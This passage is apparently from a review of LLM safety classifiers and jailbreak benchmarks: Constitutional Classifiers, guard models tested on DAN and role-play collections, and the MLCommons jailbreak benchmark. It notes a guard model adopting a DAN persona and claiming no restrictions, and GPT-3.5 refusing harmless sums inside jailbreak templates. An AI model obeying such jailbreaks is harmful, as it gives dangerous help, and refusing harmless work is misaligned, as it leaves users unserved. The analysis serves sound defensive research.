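If guards miss harmful requests inside templates because of how developers train them, a developer should be able to fix this by changing only the training examples and keeping a policy made of harm categories. Anthropic did roughly this with the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Their written policy lists forbidden subjects, and their training data include requests about those subjects rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. WildGuard's training data also included recombined jailbreak tactics, but WildGuard takes no written policy.

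The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies, such as DAN, that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because an amateur would need many correct answers in a row to build one.

### From a written policy to training examples

The policy, which the researchers call a constitution, is a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. In the version they used for their automated test, the forbidden side covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemical weapons, and evading the controls on their ingredients. The allowed side, which is much longer, includes harmless chemistry, such as how soap works. It also includes requests on other topics, even harmful ones such as fake IDs and ransomware, because this filter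 is meant only for chemical weapons.

The researchers turn the list into a training set in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes prompts for the entries on both sides of the list, then responses to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Augmentation rewrites these examples in many forms, including translations, paraphrases, known jailbreak styles and combinations of these. The meaning should stay the same, so each example keeps its label.
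3. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and responses, to hold down false positives.
4. They fine-tune language models on the mixture.

As with WildJailbreak, it matters whether harmless examples are also put into jailbreak styles. Sharma and colleagues mention augmented examples, both harmful and harmless, in the training set of their first prototype. They don't give the proportions, and they omit some details of the method for security reasons.

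The prototype's training data also included attacks that a language model had generated from descriptions of known techniques. Many of these attacks produced answers that no longer addressed the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept only attacks whose answers still contained the relevant information. They left these generated attacks out of the later classifiers' training data because the harmless questions they had added to balance them were too close to the forbidden content.

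### Separate classifiers for prompts and responses

The input classifier judges the prompt. Its instructions include a warning that a harmful request may be buried in harmless text or disguised as fictional role-play, and a rule to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden message. The policy therefore covers encoding itself as well as categories of harm, whereas a role-play prompt should be flagged only for the request it contains.

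The output classifier reads only the response. After each token, it estimates whether the full response will be harmful, and the application cuts the response off if the estimate passes a threshold. The cutoff could come too late, after the user has seen something dangerous. In a check on 10,000 responses to attacks, the two classifiers together blocked 96.7%, and in 117 cases the text before the cutoff was already harmful.

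### The automated test

For the main test, the researchers took ten questions about chemical weapons and wrapped them in combinations of jailbreak techniques from published work and their own testing. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, which removed attacks that make the answer too poor to be harmful. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the total as 10,000 prompts. Sharma and colleagues base their headline result on 5,681 held-out prompts that use techniques absent from the training augmentation.

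Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

The increase in refusals depended heavily on the topic:

| Test data | Additional share blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
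| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The first figure amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. A chemistry student would notice the filter far more than an average user. None of these sets covers harmless role-play separately.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as possible, within fixed limits on false positives. If they used the held-out attacks to do this, the 4.4% is somewhat too low, but adjusting two thresholds is unlikely to explain a drop from 86%.

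### How much the training data contributed

To compare training with written instructions, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same kind of instructions, including the warning about fictional role-play, and used it as a filter without further training. They also tried asking it to reason first and showing it 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these versions and refused fewer ordinary requests, although they were built on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

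Another experiment varied the number of kinds of rewriting used to augment the training data, while keeping the policy and the amount of data fixed. Classifiers trained on more kinds generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. This is the most direct evidence that the variety of styles matters, though the experiment didn't measure the effect of role-play separately.

Adding harmless examples generated from the policy's allowed list also improved detection of attacks by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had the pool of ordinary harmless text. The added examples probably helped by lowering scores on harmless prompts, which allowed a lower threshold that caught more attacks. With Prompt Guard 1, high scores on harmless prompts had forced a high threshold that let attacks through.

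### Human red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack the prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get it to answer ten questions. Their many techniques included role-play and DAN-style templates. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

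However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a real product. The improved classifiers refused far less, but the participants never attacked them directly.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The company lists role-play among the most successful strategies but doesn't say how many of the successes involved it. Training on jailbreak styles had not made role-play useless, at least in combination with other techniques. However, the demo's automatic grader made attacks easier by showing participants whether each answer was detailed enough.

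### What changed in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the constitution and the synthetic data but changed what the classifiers read. In the older pair, the output classifier read responses without the prompt, so a harmful response could look harmless. The new "exchange" classifier reads the response together with the prompt. The existing input classifier could do this without special training, but running it on responses as well made the system use 50% more computation.

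To cut the cost, the researchers put a cheap classifier in front, which screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the chat model's activations, the internal numbers that the model produces anyway while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two:

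final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's training addresses a problem that role-play templates would also cause. Suppose two conversations open with the same fictional setting, but only one goes on to ask about chemical weapons. Each training label covers a whole conversation, so the shared opening appears once as "harmful" and once as "harmless". If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

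w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all scored tokens. With τ set to 1, as in the paper's experiments, a token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score in both conversations and still learn from the later text that makes one of them harmful.

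The next table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
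| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings are large. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain, because the final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. If the final system were no better than the first, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the payments and half of the questions between campaigns.

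No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38% rate from 2025 as the baseline. The drop is about a third when compared with the older design in the table, and the two intermediate systems had refusal rates below 0.05%.

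### Harm categories, narrow topics and closed data

These results are evidence that a guard built on harm categories can handle templates. The classifiers filter mainly by subject, yet they stop most wrapped requests, including ones that use techniques missing from their training. The main exception to the subject-based policy is the rule about ciphers, which doesn't cover role-play.

But such a classifier, like other category guards, does not detect jailbreaks as such, so it should let through a template with no harmful payload. It should even let through a DAN prompt that asks for ransomware, because ransomware counts as allowed in its training data. Only the chat model's own training or another filter would stop that request.

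The narrow policy probably makes the task easier too. Detailed instructions for a chemical weapon have distinctive technical content that is hard to hide behind a fictional character, whereas hate speech or harassment can look much like ordinary dialogue in a story. To detect misuse more broadly, Anthropic has added another layer, in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%.

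*HaloGuard 1.0* extends the constitution method to a much wider policy of 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories. Its developers released the model's weights. The smaller version averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, but it missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's figures for ordinary traffic because the benchmarks contain many borderline prompts. Still, they suggest a broad policy is harder to enforce.

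Outsiders can't check Anthropic's results in the same way, because the company hasn't released the classifiers or their training data. Test results also don't show whether a filter is running everywhere it should be. Constantin (2026) reported such a gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on the company's risk report.

Neither paper gives a separate success rate for role-play. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) later tested the probe design on public templates and open models. Wu and Wei wrote pairs of nearly identical requests, such as which printer makes convincing banknotes and which makes convincing stage money. They put both requests of each pair into the same wrapper, drawn from four encodings and 257 public jailbreak templates, including role-play personas. A probe that detected only the wrapper would have an AUC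 of 0.5, no better than chance.

They measured error as 1 − AUC and trained probes on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With a million labelled examples, the error on wrapped requests fell steadily as the models grew, following the same kind of curve as in their five other tasks:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the model's size, and A and α are constants fitted to each task. Larger models therefore made it easier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones inside the same template. But the million examples used only 261 templates, so each template appeared thousands of times on average. If the test reused those templates, the results show how well a probe classifies requests in familiar templates, and requests in new ones could be harder to classify.

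## Ten guard models tested on public jailbreak collections

Outsiders can download many guard models, unlike Anthropic's filters, and test them on public collections of jailbreak prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such models on the same 1,445 prompts, about half of them collected jailbreaks. On average, the models did much worse on the jailbreaks than on direct requests, and worse still on new prompts written for the study. Both results are harder to interpret than they seem, mainly because of how Young chose and labelled the prompts.

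The test measured the share of attacks that each guard let through, which Wang and colleagues call the pass guardrail rate. It did not include a chat model, so it did not measure how many of the attacks would succeed.

### The 1,445 prompts

| Source | Marked "refuse" | Marked "allow" | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustAIRLab's release of JailbreakHub | 500 | 0 | Jailbreak prompts shared by users in 2022–23 |
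| jackhhao | 200 | 0 | Jailbreak prompts from a dataset on Hugging Face |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 | Direct requests, harmful and harmless |
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 500 | Ordinary prompts from conversations |
| New prompts | 135 | 10 | Written for the study |

These rows add up to 1,545, not 1,445. The published scores fit a test with 935 prompts to refuse and 510 to allow, so Young apparently left out JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests. Young's error breakdown also lists 401 and 299 prompts for the two jailbreak collections instead of 500 and 200. Both pairs total 700, so the discrepancy affects only comparisons between the two collections.

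Almost all the remaining harmless prompts are ordinary conversation, and there is no set of harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. Guard A from the earlier example, which flags every template and nothing else, would catch all 700 collected jailbreaks and accept all 510 harmless prompts. Its accuracy would be 83.7%, which would rank second among the ten real guards.

A guard can do well on ordinary conversation and still flag a lot of harmless role-play. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, tested Meta's Prompt Guard on two sets of user prompts. Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 2% of the non-jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat but 51% of those in JailbreakHub, where many ordinary prompts ask ChatGPT to play a character. Some of that 51% may be untagged jailbreaks, but probably not most.

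### How the guards scored

| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 55.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 44.8% | 89.8% | 60.7% |
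| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% |
| Llama Guard 7B, community version | 4.5% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Across all the guards, the error rate was 56.9% on TrustAIRLab's jailbreaks and 54.8% on jackhhao's. On JailbreakBench's direct requests it ranged from 8.9% to 27.8%, depending on the topic.

At least seven of the ten guards failed on each of 291 prompts. Young describes these as mostly role-play, such as DAN, and requests presented as research. Only 145 of the tested prompts were new, so at least 146 of the 291 came from the public datasets.

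### Is an empty template a missed attack?

Young marked every collected jailbreak "refuse" and doesn't report how many contain a harmful request. The share may be small, since templates with an empty slot far outnumbered those that already held a payload among the JailbreakHub prompts that Piet and colleagues sorted. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the collection with a prompt that sets up an amoral AI character but doesn't ask it to do anything.

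Under its own policy, Llama Guard is right to pass an empty template with a polite character, but Young's scoring counts this as an error. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak label, so it is right to flag the same template. Part of the 60-point difference between the two guards therefore comes from what their developers designed them to detect.

WildGuard's result is harder to explain, because the model has no jailbreak label and its developers trained it to accept harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers. Yet Young's figures imply that it flagged at least four fifths of the collected jailbreaks. If many of those contained nothing harmful, WildGuard was reacting to the wrapper, which its balanced training data should have discouraged. Alternatively, many of the prompts may contain something harmful, such as a payload or instructions to be abusive. Counting the payloads in Young's sample would settle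 this.

Labels don't explain all of Llama Guard's misses, however. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. About two thirds of those jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak, where each one wraps a harmful request. Even if every jailbreak Llama Guard caught came from WildJailbreak, it missed more than half of the WildJailbreak prompts.

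### Guards that joined in the role-play

Another part of the error rate comes from output that contained no verdict. Young used rules to read each guard's answer and apparently counted anything they couldn't read as an error. The guards let through 45.9% of TrustAIRLab's jailbreak prompts, 11 percentage points below the error rate. The difference was about 10 points on jackhhao's jailbreaks, but only one to three on JailbreakBench's direct requests.

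Some guards answered the prompts instead of classifying them. Young calls this "helpful mode" and found it in 13.6% of responses from Nvidia's Nemotron guard and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2. In one case, a DAN-style prompt got the Nemotron guard to adopt the character and say it had no restrictions. These guards are fine-tuned language models, so a jailbreak template written for a chatbot can work on them too.

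The effect of missing verdicts depends on how an application handles them. Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, labeled 12.5% safe, and gave no readable verdict on the other 37.6%. An application that blocks prompts without a verdict would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, but also 34% of the harmless ones. An application that lets them through would have stopped only half of the harmful prompts.

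The instructions given to a guard can also affect its score. Young tried seven instruction formats on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A low score in the table may therefore partly reflect an unsuitable format.

### How one collection became many tests

A collection of jailbreaks becomes a fixed test once someone saves it as a file and other people report scores on it. garak, Nvidia's open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, includes such a file, with about 700 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. Its "DAN in the wild" probe sends a model a subset of these prompts by default. Most of garak's probes for numbered versions of DAN, from 6.0 to 11.0, are now inactive by default. One that remains active tries different combinations of the parts of DAN 11.0.

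garak counts an attempt as successful if the model doesn't reply with a refusal. A model that receives an empty template and cheerfully introduces itself in character has therefore failed the test, although it hasn't produced anything harmful. This is the labelling problem from Young's study, applied to chat models.

Researchers also copy data from one collection into another, which makes tests look more independent than they are. According to Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, the creator of the jackhhao dataset took its jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, JailbreakHub. The counts are consistent with this. Galinkin and Sablotny count 666 jailbreaks in jackhhao, and *MoJE* (2024), which used the first release of JailbreakHub to build a guard, also reports 666 in that release. Young's two jailbreak sources therefore seem to be one source. If Young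 sampled both at random, and all of jackhhao's jailbreaks are also among JailbreakHub's 1,405, about 70 prompts would appear in the test twice.

The same overlap affects Kadali and Papalexakis's own experiment. They trained a detector on jackhhao, and it blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks taken from Shen and colleagues' collection. They call the test prompts distinct from the training data but don't describe checking for prompts that appear in both.

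The overlap between training and test data is documented for Nvidia's JailbreakDetect. It appears to be the classifier that Galinkin and Sablotny describe, since both have the same error rates on JailbreakHub. Their data included all 1,405 JailbreakHub jailbreaks, 666 from jackhhao's collection and 126 generated ones, which came to 1,580 after they removed duplicates. They trained the classifier on 80% of the combined data.

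| Test set | F1 score | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | 96.0 | 4.4% |
| Held-out 20% of its own data | 83.3 | 21.9% |
| ToxicChat | 28.3 | 81.3% |

Galinkin and Sablotny call JailbreakHub the most realistic of these tests, but most of it was in their detector's training data. ToxicChat's jailbreaks are also a different kind of prompt, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop. The middle row may be too low because of a labelling mistake. The researchers list all 15,140 prompts in JailbreakHub as harmless, although 1,405 of them are jailbreaks, so some jailbreaks may have been in the data under both labels.

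The collection is still in use. *SelfGrader* (2026) tests a detector on 1,000 JailbreakHub prompts, and *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) merges 48 sources into a set of 445,752 jailbreak prompts. A developer who trains on a merged set that large could easily include a test set without noticing. However, the merged set records each prompt's source, so the developer can remove a source before training.

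### The drop on new prompts

Young looked for signs of such contamination by comparing the guards' accuracy on the 1,300 public prompts with their accuracy on the 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the guards may have learned the public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it.

The public set has 500 harmless prompts and the new set has only 10, so a guard that lets nearly everything through will score much better on the public set. The last two columns below remove this effect by counting only the prompts marked "refuse". They are estimates from Young's published totals, with ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each guard accepted.

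| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful flagged, public | Harmful flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. It flagged about a fifth of them in both sets, and its higher accuracy on the public set came from accepting harmless conversation. The three most accurate guards, however, got much worse at flagging harmful prompts.

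Contamination is only one possible reason. The public jailbreaks are mostly role-play and claims that the rules no longer apply. More than half of the new prompts present a request as research or company business, without assigning a character or trying to cancel rules. Qwen3Guard's jailbreak label wouldn't apply to most of these. Even a guard that wasn't trained on any public benchmark could do worse on them.

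Some of the new labels are also doubtful. Young's examples of "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, which is ordinary safety advice. Letting such questions through counts as an error, and the guards' error rate for this group was 88.9%. One of the research-framed examples is a question about how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and a prompt in another group is a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Young reports very high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89), but they could agree with each other and still apply a stricter policy than the guards'.

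The small number of new prompts is a lesser problem. Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the 145 prompts, far less than Qwen3Guard's drop. Results for individual groups are much less certain, since several have only ten prompts. The margin also covers only chance, not bias in how the prompts were written. Young wrote them in styles expected to work, so they may be harder for guards than a fair sample of new attacks.

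Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, but this is weak evidence for Young's suggestion that it could be a better choice against new attacks. The guard caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, and many of its failures were unreadable answers. Granite Guardian 3.3's accuracy fell much more, but it caught about as many of the new prompts and far more of the public ones.

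### New attack or new source?

Two other studies varied the kind of attack and the source of the data separately. To vary the attack, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, mainly on JailbreakHub. Each time, they left one type of jailbreak out of training and then tested the detector on that type. It caught 96% of role-play prompts, all prompts that told the target model to act as a more powerful one, and 92% of those that made an ethical argument for breaking the rules.

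These figures are probably too high. The researchers had labels for only a small part of the data, so a classifier with just over 80% accuracy labeled the rest. Some role-play prompts must therefore have stayed in the training set under another label. Many prompts in the collection also share wording, even when they use different tactics. Still, the test gives little evidence that a new type of jailbreak evades a detector when the prompts come from a familiar source.

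Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. The AUC was above 0.99 for every model when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to between 0.83 and 0.92 when Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on it.

Part of the explanation may be that datasets are easy to recognise. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. Young's test has the same weakness, because every prompt from the two jailbreak collections is marked "refuse" and every OpenAssistant prompt is marked "allow".

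Fomin also removed whole categories of attack from the training data. Removing both jailbreak datasets, instead of only the one being tested, lowered accuracy on jailbreaks from 70.8% to 69.8%. Removing the whole category of direct harmful requests, again instead of only the tested dataset, lowered accuracy on those requests from 71.1% to 44.6%. Several mixed datasets, including one with role-play, apparently stayed in the training data, so the small drop for jailbreaks doesn't show that a detector can do without jailbreak examples.

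The two studies suggest that an unfamiliar source lowers a detector's performance more than an unfamiliar type of jailbreak does. A guard could therefore do badly on new prompts because it had learned what the public datasets look like, even if it had not memorised any test prompts. But both studies trained their own classifiers. Testing this on Qwen3Guard would require either its full training data or a set of new role-play templates written after its release, with the same payloads as the old ones.

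Another way to separate these causes is to keep the request fixed and change only the attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) did this for attacks that add a string of characters to the end of a prompt. The public examples of one such attack all contained the same request, so a detector could have passed by recognising that request. The paper replaced them with a set of 850 different requests and ran each one with and without the added string. It also tested in-the-wild jailbreaks, but the paired comparison covered only the added strings, not role-play.

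## The MLCommons benchmark: the same requests with and without an attack

Sending the same request with and without an attack can also show how much the attack weakens a chat model's own refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight open-weight models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and to 18.65% of the same requests with an attack. Role-play and template attacks succeeded more often than any other category.

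The October 2026 release builds on two earlier versions. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced the paired comparison as version 0.5 in *AILuminate Security* and tried it on 39 anonymous text models. MLCommons (2026) presented version 0.7, which has no test results, as a way to classify attacks before testing them.

### Hazards and attacks

The benchmark distinguishes "hazards" (categories of harm) from "attacks" (attack mechanisms). Any attack can be used with any harmful request, so the results can show separately which harms models handle badly and which attacks work.

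Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sort attacks that fit in one message into four families:

- Overt carriers openly tell the model to behave differently, for example by playing a character or ignoring its rules.
- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
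- Encoding abuse puts the request into a code, unusual characters or a rigid format.
- Composition and ordering relies on how harmless and harmful pieces fit together in the prompt.

The families divide into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Each attack is assigned to exactly one place by its dominant mechanism. Without this rule, two teams could sort the same prompts differently and report different success rates for "role-play". The taxonomy also helps a benchmark balance its attacks. Well-publicised role-play templates tend to dominate informal collections, so a model tested on one could look secure mainly because it resists DAN.

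But real templates often mix techniques. DAN assigns a character and also tells the model to drop its rules, which the taxonomy puts in separate categories. Someone has to decide which technique dominates, and version 0.7 leaves out prompts where neither clearly does. That could exclude many real attacks. When Giarrusso and colleagues had students attack a small model, most conversations mixed several techniques.

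### From 264 requests to one number

Maple and colleagues chose 264 plain requests, or seeds, 24 for each of eleven hazards. They sent about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models responded safely. For each hazard, two reviewers picked the final 24 from the top 75, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform.

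The seeds are therefore requests that most models handle safely but that can still produce harm. This avoids a weakness of JailbreakHub's forbidden questions, many of which models answered readily without a jailbreak. It also means the seeds aren't a random sample of harmful requests.

The researchers then applied published attacks to the seeds, using the settings that had worked best for each attack in trials on about 15 other prompts. They implemented twelve attacks but dropped one from the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it properly.

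To choose the models, they ranked those available from one hosting company by recent downloads and took at most one per developer in each size class. Two of the ten selected models became unavailable before testing, which left three smaller models (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five larger ones (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7).

Each model received every seed in its plain form, which gives the baseline, and in transformed versions. The main measure is the difference between the two conditions:

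Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

With unsafe rates of 11.08% and 18.65%, the safe rates are 88.92% and 81.35%, so the gap is 7.57 percentage points.

The gap is a net figure, because an attack can turn safe responses into unsafe ones and also do the reverse. A gap of 7.57 points could mean that 7.57% of responses became unsafe and none became safe, or that 15% became unsafe and about 7.4% became safe. Goel and colleagues suggested counting the changes in each direction, but the version 1.0 results don't include these counts.

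Version 0.5 had a much larger gap. The average safe-response rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, and 35 of the 39 models dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-step scale. The smaller gap in version 1.0 isn't evidence that models have improved, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed.

### Role-play and the other attacks

Role-play and template attacks got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, averaged across the eight models. Wrappers and schemas, which put a request inside a structured format, got them 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct commands to override the rules, and the two kinds of perturbation each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

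Role-play and templates added about 25 points to the overall baseline of 11.08%, while each of those four categories added between 1 and 4. The average gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Adding another spelling-change attack would probably lower it without making any model safer. Goel and colleagues had already seen this in version 0.5, where a few tactics caused most of the effect and the weak ones lowered the average.

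Direct override commands were weak here, although DAN relies on them too and similar statements contributed a lot to the effectiveness of the role-play prompt that Yu and colleagues broke into parts. Such commands may work mainly in combination with a character, or newer models may have learned to ignore them.

The rate for encoding may be low because a model that can't decode a request will give a harmless response regardless of its safety training. A more capable model might decode the request and answer it, unless its safety training covers encoded requests. Role-play usually leaves the request in plain words, so even a small model can follow it.

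The results cover eleven attacks in seven categories, so most category figures must rest on only one or two attacks. The 35.7% is best read as the success rate of a few role-play or template attacks tuned to work well, rather than of role-play templates in general. It may also leave out some fictional framing, because the taxonomy puts scenario-building in the composition family and the researchers dropped the only attack in the "content framing and deception" category.

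### Which harms the attacks brought out

The next table gives the share of unsafe responses for each hazard, averaged across models and attacks.

| Hazard | Baseline | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
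| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The attacks mostly removed the differences between hazards. Baseline rates ranged from under 2% to over 20%, but rates under attack were all between about 15% and 23%. The attacks raised rates most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, which had the lowest baselines and so the most refusals to weaken. JailbreakHub's templates showed the same pattern.

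The exact ranking is less reliable. Each baseline comes from only 192 responses (24 seeds run on eight models), and just three of the responses for violent crimes were unsafe. In version 0.5, violent crimes had one of the less safe baselines, and its gap of 19.33 points was close to the average. Sexual content had the smallest gap in both versions, so that result looks more stable.

### Small models, large models and negative gaps

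The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Since the average for all eight was 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when asked plainly.

Maple and colleagues call the difference between size classes preliminary. The limit for the smaller class was 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B counted as large. If it had counted as small, the smaller class's average gap would have been at most about 16 points. The models' ages may also contribute to the difference, since Gemma 3N and Qwen 2.5 are from older generations than some of the larger models.

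Qwen 2.5 7B was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had used it to generate prompts for one attack and to help choose the settings for others. They normally exclude models used this way, because attacks tuned on a model may work unusually well against it, but they noticed the overlap only after the test.

The negative gaps are harder to explain. A model that recognised a harmful request equally well in any form would have a gap of about zero. To get a negative gap, a model must respond safely under attack to some requests that it answers when asked plainly. There are at least four ways this could happen:

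- The model doesn't understand the transformed request.
- The judge doesn't recognise harm in an encoded or unusual response.
- The model detects the attack and refuses because of it, whatever the payload.
- The difference is due to chance. For a model with an average baseline, 264 responses give a margin of error of almost 4 points.

The third possibility resembles GPT-3.5's behavior in November 2023, when it refused even simple sums placed inside known jailbreak templates. A model like this would do well on this benchmark because the benchmark contains only harmful requests. Its caution could also be justified, since an attempt to cancel the rules makes an ambiguous request look worse.

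In version 0.5, none of the 39 text models did better under attack than at baseline. If the negative gaps are real, they could mean that some newer models have learned to recognise attacks. Putting harmless requests through the same attacks would test this. Maple and colleagues say they may test in future whether models refuse because of the attack or the request. They also suggest that refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak may inconvenience users little, but that is doubtful for requests in a structured format, which programmers use all the time.

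*Position* (2025) lists ignoring the trade-off between safety and over-refusal as a common problem in safety evaluations. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) partly addresses this by scoring 56 models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones about the same types of harm. It gives refusals more weight, but a model that refuses everything doesn't get the top score. The index also includes an adversarial test, which is described as a check on whether refusals hold, so it probably can't show whether a model answers harmless requests inside the same attacks.

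### How the judge decides, and how often it is wrong

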